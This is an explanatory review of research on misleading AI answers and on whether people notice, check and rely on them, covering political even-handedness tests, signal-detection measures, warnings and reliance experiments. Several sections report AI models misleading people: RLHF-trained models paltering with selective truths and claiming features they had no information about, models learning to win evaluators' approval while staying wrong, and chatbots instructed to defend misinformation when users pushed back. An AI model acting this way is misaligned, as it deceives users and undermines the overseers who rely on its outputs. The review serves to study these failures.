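The *Machine Bullshit* study offers rare evidence on which misleading statements do the most damage. In part of the study, Liang and colleagues had AI assistants advise buyers in a simulated shop. The buyers could see only prices and had to ask about everything else. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

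The training raised satisfaction but made the advice less honest. When Llama-3-8b had no information on whether the cheapest product had the feature a buyer wanted, it described the product as having that feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8%.

Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of statement worsened the buyers' decisions. After training, paltering (misleading with selective truths) lowered a buyer's benefit by 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims. Weasel words had no measurable effect. The study used Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which are now mostly of historical interest. An AI judge decided which statements were misleading, and human raters barely agreed on that question.

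Weasel words were the most common fault in political answers from five models of that period. The AI judge found them in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions of political opinion and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's. These rates depend heavily on what counts as a weasel word. One example in the study is "Studies suggest our product may help". Most people in the follow-up by Peters and colleagues considered a similar phrase, "this study suggests", the best way to report a finding. Such wording is accurate if there is one decent study, but evasive if the evidence is strong or doesn't exist.

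Studies can classify the same word in opposite ways. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) lists "should" as a hedge, a word that signals caution, and "clearly" and "prove" as boosters, which signal certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee treat "should be considered" as a sign that a summary has gone too far. "Should" is cautious in "this should help" but not in "patients should take this", so a program that only counts words would confuse the two uses.

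### The dispute over even-handedness

A model fails the rubric used by Wang and colleagues if it leaves two positions equally plausible, while tests of political even-handedness reward models for treating two sides alike. Anthropic has published political bias results for each of its models since February 2025, using a method called Paired Prompts. In an example from the eWeek article *Anthropic*, the tester asks a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that the law weakens it. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as uneven.

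Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic's evaluation also covers how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of OpenAI's previous models. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI".

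Someone who asks an AI for help with one side of an argument sees only that answer and can't tell whether the other side would have got a better one. Comparing matched answers will reveal the difference, which claim-checking would miss because both answers may be entirely true. The tester also doesn't have to decide who is right. With over a billion people using AI, even a slight bias toward one side could matter. A model can be fair without treating all views as equally credible. According to eWeek, Anthropic wants Claude to describe political views accurately enough that the people who hold them would agree with the description, which a model can do without endorsing any of them.

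The objection to tests of even-handedness is that equal treatment is fair only when the positions deserve it. A model that argued equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they don't would get full marks. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which uses Anthropic's rubric, measures hedging, including opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. It subtracts the hedging in a model's answer for a position from the hedging in its answer against it. If the evidence strongly favours one side, an honest model should hedge more when it argues for the other, and the test would record this as a gap.

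Testers could reasonably limit even-handedness tests to questions without a settled answer, but much would then depend on who chooses the questions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) faces the same difficulty. It compares how warmly and how helpfully models write about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, but two presidents with different records may deserve different assessments. A tilt in the same direction across many pairs would be harder to explain by such differences.

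Graders don't always agree on what even-handed means either. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded answers to 250 prompts that Claude had graded. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

*Polistemics* (2026), a newer test, scores both the fairness and the accuracy of models' reports on political parties' positions in Germany and the Netherlands, including when the information is vague, contradictory or missing. With good information, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. With imperfect information, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated party was 4.7 points for the GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. Most of the differences came from how well the models conveyed uncertainty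 and kept to their sources. Impartiality contributed little, so a test of impartiality alone would have missed most of the unequal treatment.

### Who decides what is settled?

Many political questions combine several kinds of question. For example, whether the Affordable Care Act strengthened healthcare depends on at least the three kinds in this table, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of question | Example | A fair answer | A suitable test |
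|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Did the share of Americans without health insurance fall after the law took effect? | Says yes | Both-sides answers fail |
| Open empirical question | How much did the law slow the growth of healthcare costs? | Gives the range of credible estimates and explains why they differ | Compare the doubt in the answer with the spread of expert estimates |
| Value dispute | Should the government require people to have insurance? | Describes the main positions in terms their supporters would accept | Paired prompts |

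Splitting questions this way settles much of the dispute, because few people want balance on the first question or a chatbot's verdict on the third. The remaining disagreements are about which category a question belongs to. Treating a settled fact as a value dispute leaves false claims uncorrected, and the opposite mistake lets the developer's politics pass as science.

Developers now make most of these decisions, openly or not. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models tended to give balanced answers on abortion and LGBT rights instead of a direct yes or no. On other matters of opinion, they often argued for one side and ignored the other. The paper suggests that developers can hard-code this balance. Training text could also produce the pattern, but either way users can't tell why one question gets a balanced answer and another doesn't.

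Developers know their models best, but they have customers and governments to please. Governments have the democratic authority to set policy, but that doesn't make them experts on the facts, some of which embarrass them. Scientific bodies are the best judges of what the evidence supports, and surveys can show how far experts agree. But expertise on the causes of warming doesn't settle how much a country should spend on preventing it. Wachter and colleagues would give no single body the final word, which keeps any of these groups from taking control but leaves testers without an agreed set of correct answers.

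A tester can at least publish the classification and show how much the scores depend on it. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and reasonable people disagree about whether ten of them are settled. A model that answers all ten plainly gets ten points if they are settled and none if they call for balance. If two models are five points apart, the classification could determine which one scores higher. The classification also needs a date, because questions move between categories. A balanced answer about whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers would have been fair in the early 1980s, when the question was open, but would be false balance today.

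## Experiments on whether people notice errors

Tests and audits measure how often AI answers are wrong, but not how often readers notice. Asking people how many errors they have seen doesn't measure this either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of survey participants said they had come across an AI hallucination, 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure participants wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Those who answered no could also have been affected without noticing.

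Researchers take correct answers, plant errors in some of them, and ask readers to rate each answer's accuracy or mark its mistakes. They have to leave some answers correct, because otherwise a reader who called everything wrong would get a perfect score. Litvak and Alharbi also planted errors when they studied AI reviewers.

### Hits and false alarms

Flagging a false claim is a hit, and flagging a true one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the same thing as the detection rate. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, combines the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

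d′ = z(H) − z(F)

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(90%) is 1.28. A reader who flags true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0, however many they flag. A reader who flags 84% of false claims and 16% of true ones has a d′ of about 2.

Suppose readers flag 40% of false claims and 10% of true ones. After seeing a warning that AI makes mistakes, they flag 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones.

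| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 40% | 60% |
| True claims flagged | 10% | 20% |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Criterion c | 0.77 | 0.29 |

The hit rate has risen by half, but the readers are hardly better at telling true from false. They have become more suspicious of everything. The criterion c measures this reluctance to flag, and a lower value means a more suspicious reader:

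c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

If d′ had stayed at 1.03 while false alarms rose to 20%, the hit rate would still have reached 57%. Greater suspicion alone therefore accounts for about 17 of the 20 percentage points gained in the hit rate. In 1,000 claims of which 100 are false, the readers now catch 60 errors instead of 40, but they also doubt 180 true claims instead of 90.

The formula fails when a reader catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. This happens often when a test contains only a few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the method to tests of how well people work with AI, describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors. Someone who catches four out of four then gets a hit rate of 4.5/5, or 90%. The paper also scores catching errors and leaving correct text alone as separate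 goals, so a candidate can't pass by rewriting everything.

### A warning that worked, slightly

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a real warning. They had GPT-3.5, now long out of date, answer 54 general-knowledge questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer, one with subtle fabrications and one with blatant ones. For example, the correct answer gave Napoleon's height as about 5 feet 6.5 inches, the subtly false one as 5 feet 4 inches, and the blatantly false one as 7 feet 2 inches.

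In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each rated 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For 212 of them, every answer came with a note that responses might contain inaccurate information, similar to the one ChatGPT displayed.

| Kind of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Judged inaccurate, no warning | Judged inaccurate, warning |
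|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | 9% | 8% |
| Minor error | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major error | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Unlike the invented readers, these participants got better at telling true from false, catching more errors without doubting more genuine answers. With the warning, d′ calculated from the pooled percentages rises from 0.70 to 0.93 for minor errors and from 1.32 to 1.59 for major errors.

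Participants without the warning flagged minor errors almost three times as often as genuine answers, whereas someone guessing blindly would flag both equally often. Nahar and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they write that these participants performed at or below chance.

The warning's practical benefit was still small. Many participants were unsure about an answer, which is safer than believing it. They judged 50% of the minor errors to be accurate without the warning and 46% with it. For major errors, the share fell from 27% to 23%. The warning therefore stopped people from accepting about one in twelve of the minor errors they would otherwise have believed, and one in six of the major ones, so it helped least with the errors that readers were most likely to miss. It also did not make people significantly less likely to "like" or share false answers.

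The errors labeled "minor" varied widely in subtlety. One, that the Sun looks pale violet from space, was not subtle, but the Napoleon error agrees with the popular belief that he was unusually short. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so some participants may have accepted an error because they already believed it.

### Small errors and expert readers

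Experts also miss small errors more often than large ones. In *EduPanel*, experts who judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

Overall, experts in *EduPanel* agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.77. Under the usual assumptions, d′ is √2 × z(AUC), or about 1.04, almost the same as the sensitivity of the invented readers before their warning.

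Knowing the subject probably helps people notice errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students most often reported errors in coding and technical topics, which they knew well. Students mostly complained about invented citations and facts. The paper suggests that students report these errors most because they are easy to check, and that students miss subtler errors in unfamiliar subjects. This is plausible, but self-reports can't show how many errors the students missed in any subject.

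### Chatbot or encyclopedia

The same words may also be more believable when a chatbot seems to be typing them. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) gave people in the UK the same information in three formats: a Wikipedia page, a video of ChatGPT typing the text, and a video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking it. The first experiment, in June 2023, had 556 participants and six topics. The second, that October, had 666 participants and four topics, and half of the participants saw versions without brand names.

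Half of the answers contained two to four errors. Some were contradictions that a careful reader could spot without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. Anderl and colleagues excluded the 7% of participants who looked things up, so the experiments measure what people notice without checking.

In both experiments, people distinguished accurate answers from faulty ones less well when they listened to Alexa than when they read the static page. They also did worse with ChatGPT than with the static page in the second experiment (p = 0.029), but the first found no significant difference (p = 0.212). The paper's summary says people did better with static text than with both kinds of conversational agent, which overstates the first experiment's result for ChatGPT.

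Between the two experiments, Anderl and colleagues dropped two topics that had produced unusual ratings. On one of these, the number of bones in the human body, people who saw ChatGPT or heard Alexa had rated the faulty answer slightly higher than the accurate one. With so few topics, the choice of texts could affect the results a lot.

Removing the brand names made no difference. Participants said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they rated the same information as more credible when a chatbot or voice assistant presented it. How much people say they trust chatbots is therefore a poor guide to whether they will believe a particular answer.

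A newer experiment found a clearer effect. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health claims. Each participant saw all four claims in one format (online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts) and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
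|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chat format raised ratings of the false claims but not the true ones, so it made people worse at telling them apart rather than simply making them trust chatbots more. Forum posts had an even larger effect, which suggests that the cause is something chats and forums share rather than AI itself. But the formats also differed in other ways. The articles had a photograph, and the forum username hinted at medical expertise.

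Frequent chatbot users were no more or less likely than other people to believe the ChatGPT versions. The false claims were that urine therapy works and that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. These are much larger errors than a wrong date, and there were only two false texts, so the result may not extend to subtle errors.

### Training on human approval

Training might also make errors harder to notice, because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards whatever looks right to the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after training intended to imitate this process. The study used an answer key to identify the models' own mistakes rather than planting errors.

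In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

The study trained the reading model in two ways, once on ratings of similar arguments and once on general ratings of chatbot answers. For programming, a program was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for the quick checks human evaluators make.

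| Training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct, but evaluators approved more of them. In the first reading setup, evaluators did worse than chance after training. In the second, d′ fell from an estimated 0.5 to 0.1, assuming about half of the answers were right both before and after training. The estimate is rough because Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

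The trained reading model invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 before training, so they weren't putting in less effort.

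Later work casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the reading model had seen only the beginning of each passage during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The model that scored the arguments didn't see the passage at all. The reading model could therefore learn to sound right without learning to be right.

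Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot ratings, using the newer Llama 3.1 and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was learning to earn approval at the expense of accuracy. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but when they removed the text again and kept Llama 3.1, the effect didn't return, even though accuracy stayed near chance. The change of model or the other changes to the setup must therefore matter too.

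According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the limited information realistic because human raters can't read everything either. This is partly fair, but a competent developer would at least let the model read the passage. The human results still show that evaluators under time pressure accept more wrong answers when the arguments are better, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human part, so their work doesn't show how well people notice the errors of a properly trained model.

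### Length and references

*Plausibility as Failure* examined what evaluators respond to when judging an answer. Three researchers evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds during 2025, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. Two more researchers graded the same answers and then analysed the evaluators' scores and comments.

The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. Gemini wrote 1,551 words about passengers' rights when a bus is late and Le Chat wrote 386, but the longer answer was not correspondingly better. Evaluators sometimes gave good scores to answers with outdated, irrelevant or inaccessible sources. They rarely objected to irrelevant material and often wanted more detail than the question required.

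In the last round, the questions were about things that didn't exist, and evaluators were asked on the form to report errors. One question was about changes to a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made. No evaluator reported this. The correct opening may have made the speculation that followed seem more trustworthy. Gemini also described an invented summit in Brussels and cited credible sources on its supposed topics, none of which mentioned the summit.

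The paper concludes that fluency and plausible citations conceal errors. Its examples fit this conclusion but can't establish it, because nobody compared the same error with and without references, or in good and bad prose. The three evaluators, all members of the research team, also disagreed a lot. When they scored one answer about a train journey for relevance, one gave it the lowest score, one the middle score and one the highest. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is stronger evidence about the effect of length, and it found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence.

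### Readers who know there is something to find

Participants in these experiments know they are supposed to judge accuracy, so they are probably more alert than someone who just wants an answer. Telling them what kind of error to look for may help further. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), only one to three of ten experts mentioned any specific type of hallucination without prompting. With a list of possible errors, which ordinary users don't have, five identified made-up citation details.

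Experiments also contain far more errors than ordinary use. Two-thirds of the answers in *Fakes of Varying Shades* were false, and half of those in the experiments by Anderl and colleagues were faulty. This matters because a sensible reader flags fewer claims when errors are rare. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion that minimises mistakes is

c = ln(share of claims that are true / share that are false) / d′

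A reader with a d′ of 1.03 should then behave very differently in the two settings below.

| | Half of claims false | One claim in ten false |
|---|---|---|
| Best criterion c | 0 | 2.14 |
| False claims flagged | 70% | 5% |
| True claims flagged | 30% | 0.4% |

The reader's ability is the same in both columns, but the detection rate falls from 70% to 5%. Real readers don't calculate a criterion, and they should be more suspicious when a miss could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose. Still, the detection rate in an experiment full of errors could be much higher than the rate in everyday use, even if d′ is the same. Researchers should therefore report the false alarm rate and the share of test items that contain errors alongside the detection rate.

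Other features of these experiments make detection harder than in real life. Three minutes is too short to read a long passage carefully, and participants have little reason to care about Napoleon's height. Someone making a decision about their own health might read more closely and look things up, though how often people check in free use is a separate question.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A fabrication inserted into a finished answer can clash with the rest of the text, whereas a model that makes its own mistake may then write an explanation that fits it. Researchers can reduce this difference by copying known failures. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) planted errors in four of ten statements about data. In some, the chatbot's code produced the right result but the statement misinterpreted it.

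Using models' real mistakes, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids the problem but requires a reliable answer key. To address the alertness problem too, researchers could give people faulty answers as part of another task, such as planning a trip, and ask only afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong. The usual design probably overestimates detection, but this one would underestimate it because some participants would notice an error and forget it before being asked.

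## Experiments on whether people check and rely on answers

People who ask a chatbot for help usually want to get something done, such as planning a trip or deciding whether to see a doctor. Reliance experiments give participants a goal like this and an AI system to help them reach it, without asking them to look for errors. The researchers measure what participants adopt, such as the answer they submit or the text they paste.

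Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Studies need to report both, because a remedy can reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a user working alone would get 60% right. If the user accepts every answer, they get 90 right. Now suppose a warning makes them reject half of the chatbot's answers, right and wrong alike, and use their own instead. They accept 5 wrong answers instead of 10, so overreliance has halved. But they also reject 45 right answers, and their score falls to 75, made up of 45 right answers from the chatbot and 30 of their own.

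An overreliance rate counts every wrong answer that people adopt, whether they missed the error or had doubts and used the answer anyway. It therefore replaces both the share of errors missed and the chance of reliance in the harm formula. Multiplying it by the share missed would count that share twice.

### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

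In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

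| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered the share of correct answers by 14.3 percentage points. People opened the chat on only 52.8% of those questions, and the chatbot presumably did no harm on the rest, so there were about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations (14.3/0.528). The same calculation gives about 46 more correct answers per 100 consultations when the chatbot was right.

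The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it did slightly better than those who worked alone, with about 51% correct. On these figures, it would have to be wrong on about 64% of the questions before people were better off without it. But people who had the chatbot also became too sure of themselves. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone, and this difference was about twice the gain in accuracy.

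Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from participants' answers, and some participants may have read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing. As Shaw and Nave acknowledge, deferring to a system that is usually right can also be sensible, and nobody had told the participants that this one was often wrong. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

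In a second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles but didn't follow wrong answers more often (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a time limit).

Money and feedback helped. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. Because both kinds of mistake were rarer, the group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious overall. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control group.

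This group still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Ordinary users rarely get feedback on every answer.

Money and feedback also didn't reduce the harm from the chatbot's errors. Each person answered one puzzle without the chatbot, and the share of correct answers was 64.2% with money and feedback and 42.4% without. When the chatbot was available but wrong, the shares were 45.5% and 30.7%. Its errors lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group, which had more correct answers to lose, and by about 12 points in the control group. The difference between those losses could be chance, but there is no sign that the loss shrank.

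Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the findings as significant for anyone who manages people. The findings may not carry over directly to office work, where few tasks are designed to tempt people into a mistake. Participants could also have caught every error with a little arithmetic, which wouldn't help them catch a wrong date.

### What heavy reliance looks like

A final answer doesn't show how an error got there. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people, recruited from two universities, as they worked with GPT-4. Hidden instructions made the model give plausible misinformation and defend it if challenged. There were three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

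- ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, where the model gave a wrong ranking
- summarising a 700-word science article, where the model's summary contained 11 altered details, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates"
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, where the model supplied 20 errors that people could check online, such as wrong admission prices

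For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared how well each person did with and without the model. They then cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar sequences of actions, and looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low. They identified five behaviours this way.

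| Behaviour | Task | Heavy overreliance | Light overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with editing afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Not found | Careful reading at the start |
| Returning to the AI's answer | Ranking | Before placing each item | Once, before ranking the items alone |
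| Editing | Summary | Fast scrolling, then one long paste | Small changes at precise places |
| Pausing before a question | Ranking | A long pause, a follow-up question, then acceptance | Not found |

The last behaviour is the most worrying, because these people had noticed that something might be wrong. One group of nine stopped and typed questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The model's replies supported its original ranking, and they accepted it. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with GPT and "it convinced me". Asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to catch an error it keeps repeating, and here the model's instructions guaranteed that it would repeat the error. Without those instructions, the model would sometimes have corrected itself.

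The other behaviours are weaker evidence than they look. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will keep most of the planted errors almost by definition, so pasting is partly the outcome itself rather than a sign of it. Someone who writes a very short itinerary will keep few errors even without checking anything. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the model and set tasks that were hard to finish in time without it, so some of the pasting may reflect the deadline more than trust. They didn't measure how much correct information people discarded, which means a careful editor and someone who distrusted everything could get the same score.

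Liu and colleagues suggest that software could respond to these behaviours, for example by highlighting names and numbers when someone repeatedly pastes the model's answers into their work. They haven't tested this, and they say they have too little data to predict overreliance from behaviour.

### Who looks things up

Liu and colleagues' participants were short of time, but most people can check an answer by opening another tab. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could use a web search button on every page or any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

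The errors were subtle. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but the faulty version of the chatbot gave the answer as Asian elephants, which passed a similar and more famous test in 2006.

Whether people checked depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. People were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Trust may not be the cause, because Yazan and colleagues measured it after the task, and what people found while checking may have affected it. The only other measured factor clearly linked to checking was whether people thought the question was too hard for the chatbot.

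Participants still relied on the chatbot despite all this checking. The odds that a participant answered correctly were almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Trust raised accuracy on the questions the chatbot got right and lowered it on those it got wrong, while doubting the chatbot's ability had the opposite effects. These attitudes changed how often people accepted its answers but didn't help them work out which ones to accept. Participants who knew more about AI, however, were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, with no clear difference when it was right.

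Opening more ordinary websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results, so a participant who searched could easily find a page that repeated the error and take it as confirmation. Searching should work better for errors that aren't repeated online.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so as a way to check answers. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did. The difference in accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of person who consults several tools rather than a benefit of consulting them.

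Half the participants had a "warm" chatbot that gave the same facts with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (odds ratio 2.1, p = 0.030), and the effect was almost as large for right answers (odds ratio 1.9, p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, but the other only just missed significance. The simplest reading is that a friendly tone makes people agree more in general, which would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people looked things up.

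### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

People may have more reason to trust a chatbot on the website of their airline, hospital or employer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research on such chatbots in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, but ran no experiment. They found little direct evidence, so they relied mostly on studies of other chatbots and AI search tools.

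They separate three things that studies often confuse. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. Verification can fail, for example if a search turns up a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake. All 18 studies in their summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When a remedy fails, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people had no doubts, had doubts but didn't check, or checked but didn't find the error.

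Blanchard and colleagues think it plausible that an organisation's name or marketing that presents the tool as reliable could make people less sceptical, but they found little evidence either way. None of the studies compared kinds of content to see whether people check, say, a refund policy more carefully than opening hours.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. Under this ruling, the organisation bears the cost of some errors that customers miss at first, but only if they later discover the error and complain.

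### Medical advice with and without a user

A model that gives good answers may not help if people ask it the wrong questions or ignore its answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reported a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as having a sudden, severe headache. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the correct responses beforehand.

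Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024 that are far behind current ones. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
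| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that just under half of the control group did so.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when given the full description. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

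The second loss happened between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Their low score therefore reflects both overreliance on wrong suggestions and underreliance on right ones. Their shorter lists also gave them fewer chances to include a relevant condition.

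Participants acted out a written case. A person who is actually ill can feel their own symptoms and has more reason to ask again, but may not know which symptoms matter. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing information, so the gap could be quite different today.

Tests without human participants wouldn't have revealed the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics had little relation to how well people did when using the models. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied less and were only weakly related to the real participants' results. Developers therefore have to test a medical chatbot with members of the public to find out whether the public can use it safely.

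### Do warnings, highlights and links help?

General warnings have worked least well. When Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate answers, a warning helped them slightly, but people with a task to finish may pay less attention to it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how often medical students took the chatbot's advice while making diagnoses. In another experiment, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims.

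A 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, tested three ways to reduce overreliance on AI. The AI's advice either highlighted uncertain passages to show readers where to look, carried a permanent disclaimer, or only implied the answer. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but the methods generally failed to help people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when they should have relied on it.

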